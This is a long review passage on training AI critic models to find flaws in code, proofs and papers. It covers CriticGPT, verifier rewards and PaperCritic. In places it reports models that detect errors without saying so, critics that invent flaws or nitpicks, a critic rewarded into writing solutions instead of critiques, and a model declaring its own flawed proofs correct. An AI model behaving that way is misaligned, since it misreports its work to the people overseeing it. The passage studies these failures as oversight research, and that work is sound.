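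Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, instead compared models' reasons with reasons given by people. They asked 19 models for five reasons per verdict, and even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini gave similarly accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's score for matching reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, both correctly preferred one set of advertisements over another, but only o3 identified that the rejected set exceeded a 100-character limit. o3-mini praised the winning set for its emoji and for the label "Under 100 Characters". However, a model can also score low because it gives good reasons that the person did not think of.

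A wrong reason can lead a developer to the wrong line of code. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 30.3% of ten models' correct verdicts on security vulnerabilities rested on wrong reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified one function as vulnerable, but it identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty line as good practice.

A correct verdict with a wrong reason may be a lucky guess, so it doesn't prove that the model detected the real flaw. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5, on 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, where guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 46% and 60% and identified the right type of vulnerability at most 16% of the time, so many of their correct verdicts were probably luck.

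Experiments on models' internal activity give more direct evidence that models detect errors they don't report. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic and trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. The classifier scored a corrupted chain higher than a clean one more than 98% of the time, while the models' stated confidence was nearly useless for telling them apart. However, the classifier could not predict which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the models used this information.

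*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reasoning models that recovered from mistakes researchers had inserted into the models' reasoning. The models reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so an evaluator reading the text would not learn that anything had gone wrong.

A critic may also omit a flaw because listing flaws is harder than judging them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models were much better at judging whether a given item belonged in a set than at producing the whole set, and that most of their errors were omissions. Reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap between the two tasks from 0.26 to 0.01 on the F1 scale when there was a simple rule to apply, but brought no improvement when the model had to write software tests. Finding the flaws in a research paper is more like writing tests, since no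 simple rule identifies them.

### What imitation cannot teach

A critic trained by imitation learns to mention the flaws that human labellers mention in their critiques. It can still help an individual labeller, because it draws on many people's critiques and does not get tired or careless. In the 2022 experiment, labellers found more flaws with a model trained on critiques from their own group. But Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. Evaluators most need a critic for the kinds of flaw that all the labellers overlook, but the critic gets no examples of these, and the labellers mark the affected summaries as sound in its training data.

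Imitation also gives little control over false alarms. Fine-tuning rewards critiques that resemble the labellers', and a false critique can resemble them closely. The 2022 critic also had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect. For one summary, which named three ways of accompanying Bach's motets, the model suggested using a complete sentence and making the pronouns clearer, although the summary was already a complete sentence and had no pronouns.

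The model gave these two complaints helpfulness scores below 0.04, so a threshold would have removed them. But a threshold only removes bad critiques after the model has written them, and doesn't reduce how many it writes.

Later training methods often keep imitation as a first step. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a critic that learns the format of a careful critique from examples written by a larger model, then improves through reinforcement learning. *Critique-RL* (2025) includes an example in which a critic misses an error after imitation alone and finds it after reinforcement learning, though one chosen example is weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI turned to RLHF for CriticGPT, which lets people's ratings penalise false claims and reward correct ones that no demonstrator would have written.

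## Training a critic on human ratings, as in OpenAI's 2024 work on code

Training a critic on human ratings works only if the raters can tell a good critique from a bad one. That is hard when they don't already know what is wrong with the program. A rater who reads that a library call is unsafe has to work out whether the claim is true and whether the critique missed something worse. McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by having people plant bugs in code and then rate critiques of that code.

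OpenAI's researchers chose code partly because claims about it are easier to settle than claims about open-ended conversation. OpenAI was also planning to build an AI assistant for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and expected the assistant to do a lot of programming. The questions and answers came almost entirely from ChatGPT's training data, and the researchers kept only answers that were at least half Python code.

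### Planting the bugs and rating the critiques

A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug. The contractor then writes a description of the bug, as if they had found it in code review. To keep out obvious bugs, the contractor runs an existing critic on the altered program three times and checks that the critic misses the bug at least once.

This filter is fairly loose. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each run, the bug passes the filter with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches nine times in ten still passes 27% of the time. The researchers also didn't enforce the rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and the models. They updated the contractors' critic twice during the project, which meant that many bugs had to get past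 an early version of CriticGPT and not just ChatGPT.

Next, the same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scores each critique for missed bugs, false alarms, nitpicks and conciseness, then gives it a final score for its quality relative to the others. OpenAI told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, but they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

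### Why a known bug makes raters agree

Without a known bug to check for, two raters may disagree about a critique for reasons that have little to do with its quality. One may like its style, or believe an obscure claim that the other doubts. Both may also overlook a problem that the critique left out. Many unaltered programs have no serious bug, which makes good and poor critiques of them hard to tell apart. If the raters have a written description of a serious bug, both can check each critique against it.

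McAleese and colleagues measured how often two contractors who rated the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. The contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers. They agreed significantly more often when the program had a planted bug and they could see a description of it.

Disagreement between raters matters because the reward model learns from their preferences. Suppose each rater independently picks the better critique with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% if q is 0.9 and 52% if q is 0.6. When q is 0.6, four in ten of the preferences in the training data favor the worse critique.

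To see how much the planted bugs contributed, the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on planted bugs, as expected, since they had never seen any. But they also did much worse on ChatGPT's natural errors, even though their training data should have matched those errors more closely. This is good evidence for planting bugs, although GPT-4, not people, graded this test. McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisy ratings led to a poor reward model. The shortage of serious bugs in unaltered code could also have contributed.

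### Turning the ratings into a critic

The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. The researchers trained it on all the critique comparisons and as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the computing budget allowed. They then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model would score highly, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a GPT-4 model before this fine-tuning.

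Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's claims more often right, but on naturally occurring errors it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. Part of the reason may be that the production version of ChatGPT was fine-tuned with far more data and computation. When the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT with amounts closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version. This suggests that the critique data helped CriticGPT, but that having less data and computation limited it.

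### Searching for a longer critique

McAleese and colleagues recovered some of the lost coverage with a search procedure that they call Force Sampling Beam Search. The search forces the model to quote further passages from the program, called highlights, and comment on them, so the critic cannot simply stop after its most confident complaint. It draws 28 samples in total for each program and selects critiques by the formula

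score = reward + length modifier × number of highlights

where the reward is the reward model's score. The length modifier sets how much predicted quality the search will give up for one more highlight.

In this invented example, a program has four real bugs and three candidate critiques. Critique A reports one real bug, B reports two real bugs and a nitpick, and C reports three real bugs, two nitpicks and a false alarm. Each of the last three columns shows the critiques' scores under a different length modifier, with the winner in bold.

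| Critique | Highlights | Reward | Modifier 0 | Modifier 0.2 | Modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.3** | 3.2 |
| C | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | **3.8** |

B overtakes A when the modifier passes 0.15, because its two extra highlights then add more than the 0.3 it loses in reward. C overtakes B at 0.3. C reports three times as many real bugs as A, but half of its claims waste the evaluator's time.

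The researchers could adjust the trade-off between comprehensiveness and precision without retraining the critic. They tried four modifiers and chose as their standard setting one that produced four highlights on average. The search depends on a good critic as well as a good reward model. When the researchers applied the same reward models to ChatGPT's critiques, the critiques became more comprehensive but did not reach high precision.

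OpenAI's researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a model to write code. Finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF at each setting, which was too expensive. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, later argued that the best setting depends on how the critique is used. The team accepts more false alarms in a training signal in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. For a reviewer that developers read, it puts precision first, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

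Newer models still face a trade-off between catching more flawed programs and wrongly flagging more correct ones. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a single reading by an AI auditor caught 10.7% of short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Flagging a program if any of eight readings found a flaw raised this to 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three model families caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

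### How the critic compared with paid reviewers

The human critiques in the comparison came from the same pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. Raters did not know who had written each critique, and no contractor rated their own.

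On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. They preferred it to ChatGPT's in 62.7%, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports as 63%. On planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

The planted bugs were of the kind CriticGPT had trained on, which favours the critic. The natural errors came from answers in which an earlier rater had spotted a clear problem, so people could find them, which probably favours the contractors. Neither figure measures how well the critic finds natural errors that raters overlooked, which are the ones evaluators most need help with.

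ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, without any special training as a critic, so the contractors were fairly easy to beat. McAleese and colleagues looked at the human critiques and attributed most of the shortfall to contractors making fewer comments, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. The researchers thought that some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were representative of those whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

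McAleese and colleagues measured what the critic training added by training models of several sizes, with and without it, and recording how often each missed a planted bug. Larger models missed fewer bugs. Extending the trend for ChatGPT suggested that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computation spent on learning to predict text) to match CriticGPT running without the search. The researchers call this a naive extrapolation. It also applies only to planted bugs, and this version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural ones.

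The study also returned to the 2022 question of whether models detect flaws that they do not state. On summaries in 2022, yes-or-no scores had picked better answers than critiques did. For code, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, then took the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of these cases, so a classifier's score is not a reliable upper limit on what a critic can find.

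### Problems in answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic, without the search, on a large share of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they were unlike the critic's own training data. Whenever the critic identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

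The 24% covers only the answers that the critic flagged, while the second raters' 6% was not limited to flagged answers, so these percentages do not show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all the answers, the problems reviewers found through its critiques would amount to 6% of the whole set, no more than the second raters found. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because they believed a false claim in a critique.

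The comparison is better evidence that a critic can choose which answers people should check again. Reviewers found a serious problem in about 24 of 100 flagged answers, compared with about 6 of 100 answers they checked a second time without critiques. When they started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, they found serious problems even more often and had a lower rate of false alarms.

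### What a person adds to the critic's work

In the team condition, contractors started with a text box that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often rewrote them or added their own.

On natural errors, teams of people and CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. People contributed mostly by removing bad claims. McAleese and colleagues show the rates of false alarms and nitpicks in a bar chart without printed values, but people working alone clearly had by far the lowest rates, followed by the teams, then CriticGPT, then ChatGPT.

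CriticGPT's comments on the "/safedir" program include a claim that a person might delete. After identifying the real security hole, CriticGPT also listed as a flaw that the program opened files only for reading and so ignored a possible need to write to them, though the task did not call for writing. The comments ended with a statement that all the listed issues must be addressed.

At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams' critiques contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks than those produced with any setting of the search, so the teams did more than shorten them. This is the study's best evidence for keeping a person involved.

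Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided people in 62.8%. The difference is too small to show that adding a person made the critiques worse, but there is no sign that it improved their overall quality. The value of the person's work depends on how much harm a false claim would do later.

### Choosing the correct program

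These comparisons measure the quality of critiques. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques lead people to the right verdict, with broadly negative results. They collected difficult competition problems for which ChatGPT had produced one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing program and could not run either one. Showing them a critique of each program made no significant difference.

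The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. To find hard enough problems, they had to sample ChatGPT many times before it produced a passing program, while the critic, an early version without the search, had one attempt at each program. A stronger critic with more attempts might have helped. But the critic failed on programs at the limit of ChatGPT's ability, which people also struggled to judge, and those are the programs critics are supposed to help with.

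The negative result also weakens an assumption behind the rest of the study, that a critic which finds more bugs will help evaluators rate code more accurately. But the critics in the competition test could not spot the bugs at all, so the test provides little evidence about how evaluators would have used a correct critique.

### Which limits later work has addressed

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained programs. The answers in its training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens (word fragments), and it could not open other files. Newer reviewers are largely free of this limit. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues wrote that the earlier research "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole code base and let it run code. This reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed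 change.

The 2024 study did not cover bugs that are spread across many places, and it is less clear how much has changed for these. A reviewer that can read every file could trace a fault from one file to another, but Trębacz and colleagues do not report separate results for dispersed bugs.

Bugs that people plant also differ from the mistakes that models make. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant more realistic bugs. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to insert bugs and fix them. It earned a reward for inserting bugs that made the program fail its tests and that it could fix on only some attempts. The reward didn't require the bugs to be realistic, and they drifted towards difficult but unnatural ones. Fix rates on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, most of all for bugs that people had written or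 edited.

Choi and colleagues reduced the drift by adding 900 reference bugs from people and models to the training and rewarding new bugs that resembled them. The average fix rate was 7 percentage points higher than without these changes. Their model was given the test results when it repaired code, which makes the task easier than finding a bug in a program that nobody has flagged. Still, the experiment suggests that models can plant many of the bugs only if people keep supplying realistic examples.

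There is still a worry that critics would add consistent new biases to people's ratings. A majority vote removes many of the mistakes that raters make independently, but it cannot correct a mistake that the same critique has led them all to make. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which raters answered a yes-or-no question about the explanation for a financial trade. Three raters without help all answered "no", which was right. Three others saw AI assistance that offered arguments for both answers, and all of them chose "yes", with less confidence than the unaided raters. The example was picked to illustrate the problem, so it shows only that such errors happen. OpenAI's own raters had also made mistakes after reading false claims from a critic.

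The most important question the CriticGPT study left open is whether training an author model with a critic's help makes the author better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When a critic argued against each solution, the author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and held up for longer as training continued. This supports the idea that a critic can improve the author as well as the judge's verdicts. But a model provided the ratings, on problems with definite answers, and human raters may respond to critiques quite differently.

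## Training a critic on rewards computed without human ratings

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every critique the model writes during training. CriticGPT's scores came from a reward model trained on contractors' ratings of critiques. Other researchers compute scores from a known answer, from the quality of the author's revision, from a second model's check of each claim, or from a list of good criticisms of the same work. These methods still rely on human judgement, for example in answer keys, but nobody has to rate critiques during training.

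Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The critic writes several critiques of the same piece of work, and each critique receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every critique in a group gets the same reward, the critic learns nothing from that group.

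### Matching a known answer

The simplest reward is 1 if the critic's verdict agrees with a known answer and 0 if it doesn't. If a solution ends in 42 and the answer key has 40, the critic earns the reward by calling the solution wrong.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) applied this reward to a small model that solves mathematics problems and criticises each step as it goes. Each critique has a short justification and a label, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The model first learned to imitate GPT-5's critiques of about 5,000 solutions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it whenever it labelled the final answer correctly, as checked against the answer key.

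| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

After imitation training, the critic called only 4% of answers wrong, although 27% of them were. Approving every answer would have matched the answer key 73% of the time, and the critic did so only about 75% of the time, judging by these figures. Training with the verdict reward raised this only slightly, to roughly 76%. The critic then caught nearly four times as large a share of the wrong answers, but it also rejected one in ten correct answers. If training used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, approving everything would earn the reward only half the time.

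This reward doesn't depend on the critic's explanation. A critic that calls a wrong solution wrong earns 1 even if it blames a correct step. Xu and colleagues expected the critiques of earlier steps to improve anyway, because bad critiques tend to lead to a wrong final verdict. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the share of faulty steps that the critic caught did rise, from 31.1% to 57.3%. But in one solution it still approved a step that converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

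A correct final answer can also hide earlier mistakes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, looked for responses that misquoted a table or left out needed rows. Among an 8-billion-parameter model's responses with such an error, 47% still reached the right answer on one set of questions, and 66% did on true-or-false claims about scientific tables. A critic rewarded for judging responses by whether their final answer is right would learn to approve all of these.

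Yang and colleagues therefore labelled short segments of each response instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each segment contained a misreading of the table, and a 4-billion-parameter critic was rewarded for agreeing with it. The critic's F1 rose from 69.5% to 78.2% on a balanced test set of 3,600 segments. These labels take little effort to produce, but the critic also learns any mistakes Sonnet makes. Inserting errors by simple rules took even less effort but worked less well. A critic trained on those errors improved on familiar material but got worse on financial tables and on responses from a different kind of model.

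### Seeing whether the revision improves

When the aim is to get the work fixed, the critic's reward can be 1 if the author's revision passes a test and 0 if it fails, so nobody has to decide whether the critique was well written. For example, a critique might say that a loop stops one item early. The author corrects the loop, and the critic earns 1 if the new program passes every test.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter critic this way on about 18,800 programming problems. On hard problems, few critiques lead to a working program, so an untrained critic would almost never earn the reward. The researchers therefore first ran each program and gave a model the test results as a hint for writing a critique, then trained the critic to write the same critique without the hint. In the reinforcement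 learning stage, the critic again wrote critiques without test results, and a fixed author model revised its program after reading each one.

The table has the results on difficult competition problems after one revision. All figures are percentages of the whole set of programs.

| Critic | Pass after revision | Wrong programs repaired | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
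| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Imitation taught the critic to prompt more repairs, but the author also broke almost four in ten of the programs that already worked. Reinforcement learning cut this to about one in nine, because the critic loses its reward when the author acts on a false alarm and ruins a working program. The critic isn't penalized for a false alarm that the author ignores, though an evaluator reading the same critique would still have to check that alarm.

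The critic trained only with an author of its own size and type, but it also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and to 25.5% after five. On easy problems, where the original author already passed 78% of the time, one revision added a single percentage point.

Essays can't be run against tests as code can, so a model has to judge whether a revision is better. Even if the model judges correctly, the critic may be rewarded for an improvement that its critique didn't cause. For example, if a critic asks for a livelier opening and the author instead corrects a muddled argument further down, the essay improves and the critic earns a reward for advice the author ignored.

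In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), Kim, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether better critiques lead to better revisions. A judge model rated a larger critic's critiques more highly than a small critic's, but on average they improved the author model's revisions hardly any more. Giving the same critique to a larger author produced much better revisions, so an author may be unable to carry out good advice.

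Their reward is a score from 1 to 10 from a judge model that reads the instruction, first draft, critique and revision together. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the author acted on it, whether that aspect of the draft improved, and whether the result still follows the instruction. In the essay example, the critic would get a low score because the opening didn't change.

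An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score helped authors more than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic did. It also beat critics that Kim and colleagues had trained only on the quality of the revision or only on the quality of the critique. Because a fixed critic can become less useful as the author changes, the researchers then alternated between training the critic and training the author. The author's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7. The main limitation is that the judge can be wrong about whether a weakness is real.

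### When the critic solves the task itself

A critic can also earn the revision reward by writing out the whole solution for the author to copy. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic on mathematics problems and found that, after a few hundred training steps, it increasingly supplied solutions that the author only had to follow.

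For example, suppose an author that receives a hint solves a problem half the time. The critic writes four critiques, and the author tries each one many times.

| Critique | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Useful hint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Another useful hint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Complete correct solution | 1 | +1.4 |
| Complete wrong solution | 0 | −1.4 |

Training makes the critic more likely to write the correct solution and less likely to write the wrong one, but doesn't change how likely it is to give hints. Over many problems, this teaches the critic to solve mathematics. The author's results improve, but an evaluator who wants to know what is wrong with the original work gets a second answer to judge instead. The critic also can't help with problems it can't solve.

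Polezhaev and colleagues had more success with tasks in which an AI agent must gather information over several steps. They stopped the agent at a random point, had the critic write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue separately with each one to see whether it reached the right answer. On questions that combine facts from 20 supplied passages, the critic raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. It also raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a far larger model not used in the training, from 38.6% to 51.0%. Models not used in the training gained less when they had to search Wikipedia, between 0.8 and 6.2 percentage points.

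The critic can still take over when a task requires more information, though this is harder. In one literature search, it told the agent to return a particular paper title as the final answer. The title was correct and the agent had already retrieved it, so the advice was useful, but it contained little criticism of the agent's work.

Coding agents can also solve many more tasks by copying from a critic. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, paired coding agents with a critic that read their progress every five or ten steps. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, they compared detailed critiques, which could include code, with critiques limited to general guidance. On 50 tasks, the agent solved 32 with detailed critiques and 22 with general ones. The agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final submission from the critic on 23 tasks with detailed critiques and on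 one task with general critiques. A reward based on outcomes would have favoured the critic that wrote the code.

Without using such a reward, Gandhi and colleagues trained critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate Claude's general guidance, then trained the smaller one further on pairs of critiques that Claude had ranked for correctness and clarity. The best of these critics raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

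The agent with the largest gain submitted an answer in only 36% of its runs without a critic, but in 83% with one. The critic's messages included reminders to submit before time ran out, which may explain part of the gain. Even an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic raised the agent's success rate by 8.2 points. The researchers also reported only the better of two critique frequencies for each agent, which slightly inflates the results. Still, small critics that wrote no code helped much larger agents, so a critic can be useful even if it isn't allowed to hand over solutions.

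### Checking that each claimed flaw exists

A critic can reach the right verdict, or prompt a revision that passes its tests, even if some of the flaws it reports are invented. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem at the Chinese company DeepSeek while training a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and gives the proof a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the first version of the reward was

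score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert scored a proof 0 because it assumes its conclusion, a verifier that also scores it 0 earns the full reward, even if it blames a valid step.

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the claimed issues exist and whether they justify the score, and rates the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The new reward multiplies the two numbers, along with a check on the format:

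reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

The invented complaint now earns 1 × 0 = 0. A verifier that reports no issues and gives the flawed proof a 1 also earns 0, because its score reward is 0. The product therefore rewards the verifier for detecting that a proof is flawed and giving a real reason. Once one fatal error has justified a score of 0, the verifier gains nothing by finding a second.

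With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier provided the reward too, so its scores would also have risen if the verifier had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. Mathematicians had also rated a set of analyses to train the meta-verifier, so this method needs human ratings at the start even though it computes each reward automatically.

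In later rounds of training, the two models replaced the experts. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier made several checks of each analysis that reported a problem. An analysis counted as confirmed if most of its checks upheld it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis produced a confirmed problem, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

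Repeated readings help with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. A flaw with a 5% chance of detection in each reading would escape 64 independent readings only about 4% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, the proof receives a 1 and the next round trains the verifier to approve it. Shao and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

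The proofs that a model wrote after training with this verifier are better outside evidence. Experts gave the model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The training also had to correct the model's habit of declaring its own flawed proofs correct. The model assessed each proof it wrote, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment. If a proof was worthless, the model could still earn 0.24 by accurately saying so, but it earned nothing if it called the proof correct.

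### Matching claims to good criticisms

A research paper has no answer key and usually no proof that a model can check line by line. But it may have reviews, and a critic can earn a reward for raising the same points as good reviewers. Many points in reviews are poor, so someone has to pick out the good ones first.

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, did this for 989 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2020 and 2023. They define two properties of a review point, meaning a single criticism in a review:

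- A point counts as sound exactly when everything it takes for granted is true, judged against the paper itself or what is known in the field.
- A point counts as substantive exactly when it casts at least moderate doubt on one of the paper's main claims or on the central evidence for it.

A complaint that an experiment lacks a baseline is unsound if the paper includes that baseline. Criticism of a mislabelled axis may be sound, but it isn't substantive.

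The dataset contains 23,215 points. People wrote 62.4% of them and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 graded them all and judged 27.1% both sound and substantive, 27.9% sound but not substantive, and 45.0% not sound. The last group includes the 19.1% of all points whose soundness GPT-5.4 could not determine.

Three doctoral students independently graded 226 of the points. GPT-5.4's judgements of which points were good correlated with theirs at 0.62, about the same as the students' correlation with each other (0.60). Both correlations indicate only moderate agreement, and the check covered just seven papers.

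The points that are both sound and substantive form each paper's reference list, which has about six points on average. During training, precision is the share of the critic's points that are sound and substantive, and recall is the share of the reference points that the critic covers. The reward is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a critic makes five points about a paper with six references. Three of the points are good, and they cover two references. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 2/6, so the reward is 0.43. If the critic adds five bad points, precision falls to 3/10 and the reward to 0.32.

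The critic gains much more from repeating a criticism the reviewers made than from finding a new one. Adding a point that covers a third criticism on the reference list raises the reward from 0.43 to 0.57. Adding a valid criticism that none of the reviewers made raises it only to 0.44, because precision improves but recall doesn't.

The reward needs both recall and a check on soundness. When Ryu and colleagues removed recall, the trained critic reached 65.0% precision but covered only 10.3% of the references. Without the soundness check, it covered 53.0% of the references, but its precision was 13.1%. Counting every unmatched point as wrong also hurt the critic, which then had a precision of 22.3%.

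### How PaperCritic compares with larger models

Ryu and colleagues first trained PaperCritic, a model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate the good review points, and then trained it on the F1 reward. They compared it with much larger models on 100 of the 989 papers, which they had kept out of the training data. They limited each review to eight points, used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and averaged the F1 scores of the individual papers.

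| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0% | 49.4% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 52.1% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 44.4% | 25.0% |
| PaperCritic's base model, untrained | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2% |

The training clearly worked. F1 rose fourfold over the base model, and the best model of the same size trained by earlier methods reached only 23.7%. PaperCritic's lead over the strongest large models is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is −0.8 to 12.6 points over DeepSeek and 0.3 to 11.8 points over Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 covered far more of the references, so an evaluator with time to discard bad criticisms might prefer its reviews.

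The precision and recall figures for Opus 5 also seem inconsistent. It made eight points per paper and GPT-5.4 accepted a little over two of them, yet the eight points covered almost three-quarters of the roughly six criticisms on the reference list. This could be because one point can match several reference criticisms, or because a point can repeat a valid criticism but add a false premise. But GPT-5.4 may also have rejected some points that it had accepted when they appeared on the reference list.

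The study relies on model graders throughout. GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the good points, so the recall reward largely rewards PaperCritic for making the same criticisms as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 chose which points were good, and the small model that judged soundness during PaperCritic's training was itself trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts. The small model's scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.41. Still, when Ryu and colleagues replaced it with the same model without this training, PaperCritic's F1 fell from 45.1% to 19.7%.

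PaperCritic's lead grew to 11 points when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the final marking instead of GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's marking alone, though it still depends on the reference list. In the only human comparison, seven experts each read two reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's. If the experts had chosen at random, there would have been a 23% chance of at least five preferring PaperCritic's.

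The reward also changed how the critic writes. After reinforcement learning, 71.9% of its points contained the words "can you", as in a request for more evidence, compared with none after imitation. Points with this phrase were more likely to count as sound, perhaps because questions contain few claims that could be false. The critic also tended to complain about inconsistent notation, with less success. In one case, it proposed a correction identical to the original formula.

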